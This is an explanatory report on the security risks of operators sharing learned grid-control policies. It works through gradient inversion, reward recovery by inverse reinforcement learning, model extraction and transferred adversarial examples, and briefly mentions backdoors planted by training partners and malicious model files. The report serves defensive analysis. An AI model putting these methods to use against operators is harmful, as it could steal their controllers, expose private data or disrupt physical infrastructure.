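# Security Risks When Operators Share Learned Control Policies

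## What operators exchange when they learn together, and who might misuse it

A learned control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Operators, the organisations that run physical systems such as power grids, satellite fleets and telephone networks, can train these policies by machine learning instead of writing control rules by hand. Operators with similar equipment face similar problems, so each could learn faster from what others have learned. Those whose systems are connected could also avoid working against each other. But sharing a policy creates security risks, because whoever receives it can copy it, search it for weaknesses and infer private facts from it, and the connection that carries it gives an intruder another way into an operator's computers. Operators can instead exchange more limited information, such as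 a price or a schedule. How much this lowers the risk depends on what they send and whom they have reason to fear.

### Two operators, two batteries

Two neighbouring electricity distribution operators, A and B, might each have a large battery on their part of the grid. A supplies a suburb with many solar roofs, and B supplies a district with one large factory. All their power comes through a single transformer of limited capacity. Each operator wants a controller that charges its battery when electricity is cheap and discharges it when electricity is expensive, without the two batteries together overloading the transformer.

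Haider and Mason (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, simulated a similar case in which five dairy farms with batteries share one power line. At each step, a farm's controller observes the price of electricity, the battery's charge level and the farm's demand, and sets the rate at which the battery charges or discharges. It then receives a score, called a reward, which starts at zero and loses 6 to 14 points for each unit of power the farm drew, depending on the price at that hour. If the five farms together drew more than the line's limit of 12 units, every farm loses another 20 points per unit of overload, including farms that did nothing to cause it.

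Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using such scores. The controller tries actions, the grid (or, more safely, a simulation of it) responds, and a training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy network in the dairy-farm study has about 4,500 adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. If A and B used networks of the same size, either operator's policy would fit in an email.

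Many training methods also learn to estimate future reward. Suppose that at six o'clock on a winter evening, A's battery is 60% full and the price is near its peak. A *value function* gives one number for that state, the total reward A can expect from then on, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. The *action-value function*, or *Q-function*, gives a number for each action in that state, perhaps −40 for discharging, −55 for waiting and −90 for charging. A controller with a good Q-function needs no separate policy because it can take the action with the highest Q-value, here discharging, as Zhuo, Feng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With only the value function, A would have the −40 but would need a model of how the grid responds to find the action that earns it.

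A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per network parameter, that gives the changes to make based on a batch of training data. The training program computes the gradient from, for example, 40 steps of battery operation, moves every parameter slightly in the direction indicated, and repeats this with new data. Because the program uses A's demand readings in the calculation, the gradient contains traces of them. *Gradient inversion* is the attempt to reconstruct the readings from those traces.

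### Why they would learn together, and how

The events that matter most to a grid controller are often rare. An operator might see a transformer fail on a cold evening once in twenty years. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with security agencies from six other countries, lists capturing safety-related edge cases among the difficulties of industrial data. Pooling experience should help. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), generator controllers that combined their policies and then adjusted them locally stabilised a standard test grid after every tested fault that was absent from their training, and took 72.4% less time than a baseline controller. That comparison does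 not isolate the gain from pooling, because the new controllers differed from the baseline in several other ways, including the readings they received from electrical neighbours.

Some operators' data lacks rewards as well as rare events. Zhuo and colleagues consider a participant that records only states and actions, and so cannot learn a policy alone. B would be in this position if it logged its battery's behaviour but not the costs.

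A and B also affect each other. If both charge at two in the morning because power is cheap, they may overload the transformer even though each acted sensibly. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) simulates three linked microgrids, which are small local grids that may belong to different utilities. The voltages in each microgrid depend on control actions in all three. Controllers that shared part of their learning trained better than those that learned entirely on their own.

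Energy companies hesitate to pool raw records, even security logs, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Data Sharing for Energy Delivery Systems*, because a competitor, or an attacker who broke into the shared database, could work out the layout of their infrastructure. Satellite operators are similarly reluctant to share their data. Three arrangements other than pooling raw records are common.

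Operator A can train a policy and give operator B the file. B tests it, perhaps trains it further on local data, and deploys it. The exchange happens once, and B receives the whole policy.

In *federated reinforcement learning*, participants keep their raw data and send model updates to a *coordinator*, the server or body that combines them and returns the result. In Haider and Mason's scheme, the five farms start each round with the same policy. Each farm runs its battery for 40 steps, adjusts its copy of the policy and sends the new parameters to the coordinator, which returns their average. This repeats for 30 rounds. Plain averaging worked badly, but when the coordinator gave more weight to farms with high reward and little responsibility for overloads, the average overload attributed to a farm during a test run fell from 9.77 units to 0.90.

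Federated learning can keep less secret than one might expect. The farms keep their records, but each sends the coordinator a complete policy in every round, and the coordinator also needs their actions to compute the overload. In the system described by Mukherjee and colleagues, each microgrid shares less, keeping its policy and sending only the network that estimates Q-values. They regard those parameters as less sensitive than raw measurements, but did not test this by attacking them. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, warns that inference attacks on the combined models could undermine the privacy that participants gain by keeping their records.

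In the remaining arrangement, the operators train separate controllers that must coordinate. A and B share no learning and exchange only what they need to stay within the transformer's limit. Suppose the limit is 12 units, A plans to draw 7 and B plans to draw 8. A coordinator can put a price on transformer capacity and raise it in proportion to the excess until A and B reduce their plans to fit. This price, called a *dual variable*, measures the value of one more unit of capacity and falls to zero when there is capacity to spare.

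### What can pass between them

*Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts distributed learning into four levels by what participants share: data, models, knowledge extracted from the data, and results. Controllers need a finer list, ordered here from the most complete to the least.

| What A sends | What it contains in the battery example |
|---|---|
| Raw operating records | Prices, charge levels, demand and battery actions, step by step |
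| Full policy | The network's layout and all of its roughly 4,500 parameters |
| Gradients | The change to each parameter that last week's records call for |
| Q-values or network outputs | Scores for charging, waiting and discharging in particular states |
| Value estimates | One score for each of those states |
| Dual variables | The price of one more unit of transformer capacity at 6 p.m. |
| Planned actions | The battery's charging schedule for tomorrow |

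The entries are ordered by how much of A's knowledge reaches B, not by risk. A gradient computed from a single day's readings may reveal more about those readings than a finished policy trained on years of them. A charging schedule contains almost nothing of the policy, but an electricity trader who had it a day early could profit at A's expense. One Q-value also reveals little, but a partner who received enough of them might reconstruct the network that produced them. Zhuo and colleagues added random noise to the outputs their participants exchanged for this reason.

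### Four harms

If A has spent two years on its policy, anyone who obtains a copy gets the same controller without doing that work. A thief may not need the file, because *model extraction* builds a working copy of a model from its observed inputs and outputs, in this case what A's battery does at each price, charge level and demand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes extraction as often a step toward other attacks.

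One of those further steps is an attack designed against the policy. Someone with *white-box access*, which includes the parameters, can calculate which small error in a demand reading would make A's battery charge at the evening peak. *Black-box access* includes only inputs and outputs, so the attacker has to search for such an error by trial or practise on an extracted copy. Either attacker must still falsify the reading or create the real condition, as a large customer could by switching on machinery. A participant in the training can instead plant a weakness such as a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a policy shows only when a chosen trigger appears, for instance an unusual sequence of prices.

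A policy can also leak private facts without any attack on the battery. B's policy adapts to its factory's working hours, so someone who studies the policy carefully might recover them. CISA's guidance cautions that short-lived measurements such as voltages and flow rates may persist in statistical form inside a model that learned from them. In mining, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (2025) considers an outsider who intercepts models and infers a mine's mineral resources or the number of its miners. The usual protection is *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an operator releases, which operators usually achieve by adding noise. It protects a hospital patient better than it protects B, because the factory's shift pattern runs through thousands of records and hiding the influence of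 any one of them leaves the pattern in place. The Information Trust Institute notes that existing protections concentrate on individual privacy and neglect the confidentiality of enterprises.

An intruder gets in through the channel that carries the exchange or through the file the recipient loads, and the policy's contents have little to do with it. Many models travel in a format named pickle, which executes stored instructions when a user loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and describes malicious examples that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control. Switching to a format advertised as safe does not remove the risk. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown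 flaws in mechanisms of that kind, each of which let a crafted model run an attacker's code. A and B have an easier problem than a public library does, because they can agree on the network's layout beforehand and send only the 4,500 numbers, in a format that holds nothing else. An intruder could still get in through the channel.

### Three adversaries

A *curious partner* follows the agreed procedure but studies whatever it receives. The coordinating server may also be curious, so *SecureGate* (2026), which concerns organisations that jointly train language models, treats the server and the collaborating organisations as separate threats. *Secure aggregation* defends against the server by using cryptography to show it only the sum of the participants' updates. It gives little protection between two operators, since B can subtract its own update from the sum to get A's. Larger groups face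 a similar problem when participants collude, and the mine-safety study includes collusion in its threat model.

A *malicious partner* does not follow the procedure. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls some of the participants. The attacker corrupts their training records or sends bad updates to stop the shared policy from improving or to steer it toward poor behaviour. The strongest attacker it considers also knows every other participant's update and the coordinator's rule for combining them. A malicious partner can also exploit the rule itself. Haider and Mason's scheme relies on farms to report their own rewards and gives more weight in the average to those that report higher rewards, so a dishonest farm would have a reason to exaggerate.

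An *outsider* is not part of the arrangement and breaks into a partner's or the coordinator's systems, or eavesdrops on the connection between them. A may trust B entirely and still have its policy stolen because B's server was easy to break into. An outsider who breaks into B gains access to whatever B holds, and can send A an update that appears to come from B. A coordinator that serves many operators is a more valuable target than any one of them. CISA's guidance similarly warns that attackers could use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted physical effect.

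### From the office network to the battery

Harming the battery itself requires one more step. *Information technology* (IT) is an operator's office and data systems. *Operational technology* (OT) is the equipment that controls physical processes. CISA's guidance places both in the layers of the Purdue model, an established map of industrial networks. From bottom to top, the layers are sensors and switches, local controllers, the screens and servers staff use to supervise a site, and business systems. A's battery controller belongs near the bottom, while the computers that train its policy and the link to B would more naturally sit at the top.

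Learning requires operating records to travel up to the training computers and each new policy to travel down to the controller. An intruder can follow the same route. After breaking into operator B, the intruder can send operator A a malicious file over the trusted link and run code on A's training server. There, the intruder can find the passwords or the open connection that A's engineers use to install new policies. Attackers have reached control equipment before, including at Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025.

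CISA recommends that operators push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no lasting access back into it. This works for the records, which only need to leave, but is not enough for the policy, which has to come back in. A could run the whole exchange with B on the IT side and bring in only versions that its engineers have tested, through the guarded entry points that the guidance prescribes for any new connection. Frequent updates make this harder to sustain. A single finished policy needs one inspection, but with 30 rounds of averaging A would have to inspect 30 versions and could miss a problem in any of them, unless it leaves the live controller unchanged until training ends.

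## What each exchanged quantity reveals in theory

Suppose operator A sends operator B one of these quantities, and B has unlimited time and computing power to study it. Mathematical analysis can show what B could and could not infer about A. Most of these results assume a controller that has learned its task perfectly, which real controllers only approximate.

Let s be the current state, a the action, r(s,a) the reward and s′ the next state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each s′ given s and a. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The *Bellman equation* links the Q-function to the value function V:

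Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) is the highest Q(s,a) available in state s

E stands for the average over possible next states. An action's value is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

### Full policy

If A shares its policy network, B can run it on its own computers and see what A's battery would do at any price, charge level and demand, including combinations that have never occurred on A's grid.

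Whether B also learns why A behaves this way is less obvious. A's reward may contain commercial secrets, such as the wear that A charges against its battery for each cycle or a penalty in a supply contract. Working backwards from behaviour to reward is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and its central result is that the answer is never unique. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and replace the reward r with

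r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policy is best. The reason is that the added terms cancel over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁) and leaves a smaller term for the following step to remove. Over a long run only −Φ(s₀) survives, and that depends on where the battery started and not on what it did. The new Q-function is therefore Q(s,a) − Φ(s), an identity that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derives directly from the Bellman equation. At six in the evening A's Q-values were −40 for discharging, −55 for waiting and −90 for charging. If Φ is 10 in that state, they become −50, −65 and −100, and discharging is still best. B sees the same policy in both cases and cannot tell which reward A used.

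A policy that always takes the best action reveals even less, because Q-values of −40, −41 and −42 would produce the same behaviour as −40, −55 and −90. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, outside a trivial case with one state and two actions, the best actions are not generally enough to determine how the reward ranks all the other policies.

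Many training methods, however, produce policies that choose partly at random and favour better actions. In the standard form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ sets the amount of randomness. With λ = 10, A's battery would discharge about 81% of the time, wait 18% and charge 0.5%. B can take the logarithm of the ratio between the first two probabilities, multiply by 10 and get 15, exactly the gap between −40 and −55. Economists use the same formula to infer people's preferences from their choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two fields study the same model under different names.

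B still doesn't know the level of the Q-values in each state, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that B could pick any value function and find exactly one reward that fits both it and A's policy. Suppose A's battery has 240 states (24 hours and 10 charge levels) and three actions, so the reward consists of 720 numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 480 independent numbers. The missing 240, one per state, are the value function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, which describe real charge levels better than ten steps do.

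*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of a policy is always a reward that fits it. B could quickly compute this reward from A's policy and use it to train a controller that behaves like A's. This reward would reveal nothing about A's finances beyond what the behaviour already showed.

This gives A some protection, but less than it first appears, because B usually knows other things. Kang sets out a result by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showing that if B knows the reward for one action in every state, the dynamics and the discount factor, it can recover all the other rewards. The policy gives the differences in value between actions. Given the known reward, V is the only unknown in the Bellman equation for that action, and the equation has a single solution. B can then calculate the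 remaining rewards from V.

A battery operator could easily be exposed in this way. When A's battery waits, it does not wear, and A pays only the market price for its suburb's demand. B knows the price, and the demand is part of the state. If B also knows the overload penalty, perhaps because the two operators agreed on it, B knows the reward for waiting in every state. A's randomised policy would then reveal the wear cost that A assigns to charging and discharging.

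A second policy can substitute for a known reward. Cao and colleagues show that two policies trained on the same reward, under sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, determine that reward up to a constant. If A shares its policy, later installs a larger battery and shares the retrained policy, B may be able to solve for costs that neither policy reveals alone.

Where the ambiguity remains, it limits what B can predict. B might want A's reward to predict how A will behave after the grid changes. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred under one set of dynamics can have the largest error their measure allows under slightly different dynamics. This is a worst case that depends on rewards that may vary with the next state, so an attacker who knows the general form of A's costs would do better. Still, the result means that copying A's current controller is much easier than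 predicting A's next one.

B could also use the policy to learn about A's grid. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who knows the reward, can query the policy, and wants to learn the dynamics. Again, many possible dynamics fit the policy, so the attacker needs extra constraints or a list of candidates. For simulated robots that had learned to navigate buildings, it was enough to assume ordinary features of a floor plan, such as connected free space and a single goal. A search among such plans reached an average recovery rate of 95.83% for one type of training. The laws of electricity and the short list of standard transformer sizes might similarly constrain a search for A's grid.

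### Q-function and value function

A Q-function gives B the policy and, if B knows the dynamics, the reward as well. B only has to rearrange the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

If γ = 0.9 and the average value of the next state after waiting at six o'clock is −40, then the Q-value of −55 for waiting implies a reward of −55 + 0.9 × 40 = −19. The Q-function removes the ambiguity about Φ because it contains the level that the policy leaves out.

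Real Q-functions are estimates, and this calculation subtracts one large estimate from another. If each Q-value could be wrong by 2 points, the recovered reward could be wrong by 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points, a fifth of the 19. B would learn A's behaviour much more accurately than A's costs, because small errors seldom change which action ranks highest when the gaps are 15 points or more.

Klassen's identity suggests a partial defence that takes little computation. Before sending its Q-function, A could subtract a secret number Φ(s) from all the Q-values in each state s. B would still find the right action in every state but would compute the wrong rewards. Magnac and Thesmar's result explains why this defence fails if B knows the reward for one action. The defence also does not protect the policy.

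Sharing a Q-function is therefore no safer than sharing the policy it implies. In Mukherjee and colleagues' design, microgrids share Q-networks but not policies, yet a recipient that can supply a Q-network's inputs can search for the actions it scores highest. Early in training, these may differ from the actions the policy takes, because the network is scoring a policy that is still improving. By the end of training, the two sets of actions should nearly match.

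If B receives only the value function V, B has to choose the action that maximises r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], as Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This requires knowing both the reward and the dynamics, and B might know neither for a satellite fleet or a telephone network.

For a battery, B could itself write down much of the model, because charge falls by the amount the battery delivers and the price of electricity is public. Suppose A's value function gives −30 for one o'clock with the battery 60% full, and −33 with it 50% full. That tenth of the battery is worth 3 points to A at one o'clock, or 2.7 points at noon after discounting. If it covers 0.25 units of demand, A gains by discharging it at noon whenever the price is above 2.7 / 0.25 = 10.8 points per unit, as long as no overload is in prospect. A trader with A's value function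 could therefore work out the price at which A's battery starts to supply power. The trader would need only the differences in value between states, since Rawat and Rust note that shifting the whole value function by a constant leaves the best actions unchanged.

### Gradients

The records behind a gradient can be surprisingly easy to extract. The simplest case is a linear Q-function, which multiplies a list of features φ(s,a) by a list of weights and adds up the results. Training compares Q(s,a) with a target y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, and tries to reduce half the squared difference. For a single record the gradient is

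(Q − y) φ(s,a)

which is the list of features multiplied by one number, the error.

Suppose A's features are a constant 1, the load as a fraction of its maximum, and the battery's stored energy as a fraction of capacity. A computes a gradient from one record and sends (−0.4, −0.32, −0.1). The first feature is always 1, so the first entry is the error, −0.4. Dividing the other entries by it gives 0.8 and 0.25, so B learns exactly that the load was at 80% of its maximum and the battery was a quarter full. If A multiplies the gradient by a step size before sending it, the division cancels the step size too. Many Q-functions have separate weights for each action. The gradient is then zero for every action that A did not take, so B also learns which action A took.

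Neural networks have the same weakness. In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a constant called a bias. The gradient for a weight is the unit's error signal times one input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that gradients could leak local data to a curious server and proposed encryption that lets the server add up gradients it cannot read. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) states the layer result as a lemma, which needs only one unit with a non-zero bias gradient. Convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights across their input, do not allow this division,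 but they yield a system of linear equations. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that an attacker can solve this system when the layer has enough filters to determine every unknown.

The reward is harder to recover. A coordinator knows the current weights because it sent them out. If they are −2, −3 and 4, it can compute Q = −2 − 2.4 + 1 = −3.4, and since the error was −0.4, the target y must be −3.0. But y is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and different pairs can give the same total. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1.2 followed by a state worth −2 gives −3.0, and so does a reward of −0.3 followed by a state worth −3. Nothing else in the gradient distinguishes them. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, call the wrong answers pseudo-solutions and rule many of them out with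 outside knowledge, such as the plausible range of rewards and a model of which states can follow which. For A's battery, a public tariff would help in the same way. A coordinator that knew the load, the action and the price could compute the reward, subtract it from y and divide by γ to get the value of the next state, though many different states might share that value.

All of this assumes a gradient computed from one record. Operators normally average over a batch, and even two records spoil the division:

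| | Error | Load | Storage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | (−0.4, −0.32, −0.1) |
| Second record | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.2, 0.06, 0.18) |
| Average sent | | | | (−0.1, −0.13, 0.04) |

Dividing the average by its first entry gives a load of 1.3 and a storage of −0.4, both impossible. The division always gives an average of the records weighted by their errors, and errors of opposite sign can push that average outside the possible range. When the errors are similar, the result is close to the true average load. Averaging can therefore hide a day's individual readings and still reveal roughly what the average load was.

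How well a batch gradient hides the readings depends on the size of the network. With this linear Q-function, forty records contain 120 unknowns (a load, a storage level and an error for each), but the gradient supplies only three equations, so an attacker could not recover the records without other information. A network like the one in Haider and Mason's dairy-farm study would supply about 4,500 equations, one for each gradient entry, far more than the 160 unknowns in 40 steps (120 readings of price, charge and demand, plus 40 targets). Gradient inversion attacks search for records that fit these equations. The equations are complicated and some may be redundant, so an attacker may still be unable to solve them, but a batch of 40 does not guarantee safety.

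Secure aggregation adds another layer of averaging, across operators. In a common design, each pair of operators agrees on a list of random numbers, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. Each gradient looks like noise to the coordinator, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The coordinator then holds what it would have received from one operator with a larger batch. It can no longer attribute a reading to A, but it can still learn whatever the sum reveals about the group's records. So can the participants. Each receives the updated weights and, if training uses plain gradient steps, can recover the sum by subtracting the previous weights and dividing by the step size. Nine colluding operators out of ten could then subtract their own gradients from the sum, which would leave A's gradient free of the random numbers.

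### Dual variables and planned actions

A price contains almost nothing of A's controller, but A's response to a price can reveal its costs. Suppose the coordinator asks A to free some transformer capacity at busy times and offers a price λ (here a price, no longer the randomness of a policy) for each kilowatt. Freeing the first kilowatt costs A an amount a, and each further kilowatt costs b more than the last, so that the marginal cost of freeing q kilowatts is

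λ = a + bq

A frees capacity up to the point where the next kilowatt would cost more than the price. It frees 10 kilowatts at a price of 30 and 20 kilowatts at a price of 40. The price and quantity both rose by 10, so b = 1, and 30 = a + 10 gives a = 20. After two exchanges, the coordinator has A's whole cost curve and can predict that A will free 30 kilowatts at a price of 50. It can also calculate that the first 10 kilowatts cost A 20 × 10 + ½ × 10² = 250 in total. The coordinator paid 300 for them, so next time it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 251.

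The derivation assumes that marginal cost follows a straight line and that a and b are the same on both occasions, which is doubtful if one was a mild afternoon and the other a cold evening. It also assumes that A responds to the price honestly, without holding back capacity to drive it up, and that the battery is not full, empty or at its maximum rate, since at those limits the quantity stops responding to price. With more exchanges, an observer can relax some of these assumptions by fitting a curve through many points and letting it vary with the weather.

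The observer must also see A's own quantity. If it sees only the price, it has one equation with three unknowns. If it sees the price and the total from many operators, it learns how the group responds but not who contributed what. With only two operators, B can subtract its own quantity from the total to get A's, just as it could with gradients.

Planned actions reveal a little of an operator's policy and something about its demand forecast. A's charging schedule for tomorrow shows what its policy would do along one expected sequence of states, but not how A would respond to anything unexpected. The schedule also depends on A's demand forecast. If B, whose district contains the large factory, sent A a schedule with no charging before the usual morning peak, A might guess that the factory was closing for the day.

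### What a recipient can never learn from a summary

A general theorem sorts these cases. *Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be a private fact about B, such as the factory's shift pattern, let π be B's policy, and let Z be anything computed from π without looking at the data again. The *data processing inequality* states that

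I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;π)

Suppose the factory uses one of four equally likely shift patterns, which is two bits of uncertainty, and a careful study of the policy would narrow them to two, which removes one bit. A list of B's actions in chosen states, a simplified copy of the policy or a noisy version of its outputs can then remove at most one bit on average, because anyone who holds the policy could compute the summary or add the noise themselves. Skalse and Abate use a version of this result without probabilities, in which anything computed from an object leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the object itself.

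The inequality measures information but not the effort needed to extract it. Anyone with the policy could in principle find an input that makes A's battery charge at the evening peak, but the search might take months of computing. Publishing the input would add no information in the theorem's sense, but it would help an attacker a great deal.

The theorem covers only quantities computed from the policy alone. Gradients, value functions, market responses and schedules all draw on other private data. A's original reward and the version altered by Φ lead to the same policy but different value functions, so a value function can reveal costs that cannot be inferred from the policy. Similarly, two operators with identical policies but different loads on Tuesday will send different gradients that night. Sharing one of these quantities instead of a policy therefore reduces total exposure only if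 the other private data it reveals is less sensitive than the policy information it leaves out.

### Repeated releases

Releases can also reveal more in combination. One policy left A's reward ambiguous, but two policies from different conditions could determine it. Similarly, A's cost curve was determined only once a second price and quantity pair was known. If a coordinator publishes the total demand of five farms and the total of four of them for the same hour, anyone can subtract to get the fifth farm's demand.

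Differential privacy turns this accumulation into a number. Let M be a procedure that takes a data set and releases something partly random, such as a gradient with noise. M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

When ε (epsilon) is small, any given output is nearly as likely with one of the two data sets as with the other. With ε = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one as under the other. Someone who initially thought A was equally likely to have used either data set could be at most 52.5% confident of which one it was after seeing the release. A survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) lists differential privacy and encryption among the main defences.

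The protection makes the released figure less accurate. Suppose A wants to release its average load over 40 readings, each between 0 and 1. Changing one reading can move the average by at most 1/40, or 0.025. The standard method adds random noise whose typical size is 0.025 divided by ε. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.25, which would obscure most of what a partner wanted to know about a load of 0.8. For ε = 1 the noise shrinks to 0.025, but the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises to about 2.7.

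Under the basic *composition* rule, the ε of successive releases add up. If A uses the same records in 30 rounds of federated training with ε = 0.1 in each, the total is 3, and an observer who began with even odds could reach 95% confidence. When each ε is small, more refined accounting gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but it allows a slight chance that the guarantee fails. This helps in runs of hundreds or thousands of rounds but makes little difference for 30.

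The same addition shows how weak the guarantee is for a pattern such as the factory's shifts. If the pattern affects one record on each of 250 working days, an ε of 0.1 for a single record becomes 250 × 0.1 = 25 for all 250 records. Since e^25 is about 72 billion, the limit gives no practical protection. An operator that wants to hide the pattern has to define a "record" as its whole data set and accept much more noise.

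### Many copies

So far B has been the only recipient, but an operator that joins a federation may give its policy to many others, and an outsider could steal it from any of them. Suppose ten operators hold the same policy and each has an independent 3% chance per year of a breach that exposes it. The chance that at least one of them leaks the policy in a given year is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Over five years at the same rate, it is about 78%.

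The 3% is an illustration, and independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all ten holders rely on the same remote-access product, one flaw could expose them together. If each holder's yearly risk stays at 3%, this overlap lowers the chance that any copy leaks in a given year, down to 3% in the extreme case where they always fail together. However, several operators then suffer an intrusion at once. The holders will also differ in how careful they are. If nine have a yearly risk of 1% and one has a risk of 15%, the yearly chance of a leak is about 22%, and most of it comes from the one weak member, whose security A may have no right to inspect.

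The contents of the copies matter as much as their number. A stolen policy describes A's behaviour until A retrains and replaces it, because A cannot recall the copy. Ten partners who each hold yesterday's transformer price are also ten targets, but a thief would gain little from any one price. If the partners have kept A's responses to a year of prices, a thief could use them to estimate A's costs.

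## Experiments on copying and exploiting a policy

In the theory, B had unlimited time and computing power. In experiments, an attacker has a training program and a fixed number of observations, usually in a simple simulated task, and researchers measure how well the attacker can copy or exploit the policy. Most of the basic results date from 2019 to 2021. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still describes extraction attacks on policies as limited compared with those on other neural networks. Newer work has concentrated on attacks that need less access, on inferring how a policy was trained, and on marking a policy so that its owner can recognise a copy.

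### Copying a policy from its behaviour

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presented the first model extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning policies. The attacker has black-box access, which means it can run the target policy in its normal environment and see each state and the action that follows. It does not know the network's layout, parameters or training method, and it cannot see the probabilities behind the actions.

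The attack starts by inferring which method was used to train the target controller, because different methods produce controllers that behave differently. Chen and colleagues used five methods to train 250 controllers for each of two tasks, the video game Pong and Cart-Pole, in which a controller keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They then trained a classifier to recognise the method from a sequence of actions. The classifier named the right method 82% of the time in Cart-Pole, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and did better in Pong. When the researchers changed the targets' training settings or added a layer to their networks, accuracy in Cart-Pole was still between 72% and 80%.

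The attack then uses *imitation learning*, which trains a controller to behave like a demonstrator. One network produces behaviour, a second is trained to distinguish it from the target's, and the first is trained until the second no longer can. Chen and colleagues tested this step only on Cart-Pole and reported 100% performance, meaning that the best copies earned as much reward as the target. Producing such a copy sometimes took several attempts, and copies built with the wrong training method rarely scored well. Any competent controller can reach Cart-Pole's maximum score, so equal rewards are weak evidence that the copy resembles the target.

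The 97% figure is better evidence of copying. For one training method, the copy's action probabilities nearly matched the target's in 97% of states, meaning that a standard measure of their difference was below 0.05, where zero is a perfect match. This threshold is fairly loose, since a copy that pushed left 70% of the time where the target did so 50% of the time could still pass. Even so, a controller that the researchers trained from scratch with the same method behaved quite differently from the target, so the copy must have learned habits specific to the target.

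Chen and colleagues estimate that the imitation step takes about as much work as training a new controller. However, the thief does not have to design a reward function, because imitation does not require one. If A spent most of its two years deciding how to weigh battery wear against overload penalties, a thief would benefit from those decisions without having to make them. The thief would still need a simulator to train the copy in.

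A fellow operator is well placed to obtain a copy of a policy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes extraction as most straightforward for attackers whose data resembles the target's training data, and operator B's records of its own battery probably resemble operator A's. Attackers without such data have to find out which states the target normally encounters. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Stealthy Imitation, a method that sends the target queries and adjusts them until they resemble its usual inputs. An operator that offered its policy as an online service would be exposed to this attack. If A's policy only runs A's own battery, outsiders cannot send it queries.

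### Attacking the original through a copy

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network responds wrongly, such as the false demand reading that makes A's battery charge at the evening peak. An attacker without the network's parameters can look for adversarial examples on a copy, which may also work on the original.

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) measured how often a small change in the readings that alters a copy's action also alters the original's. Behzadan and Hsu trained Cart-Pole controllers with three methods and built copies of each from 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of its behaviour. Their attacker can see the target's states and rewards and has a replica of its environment. At each step of an episode, they looked for a change that would work on the copy, then tried it on the original.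 The table gives the average number of successes per 500-step episode.

| Target's training method | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, which learns a Q-function | 3.3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C, which learns a policy and a value function | 22 | 151 | 156 |
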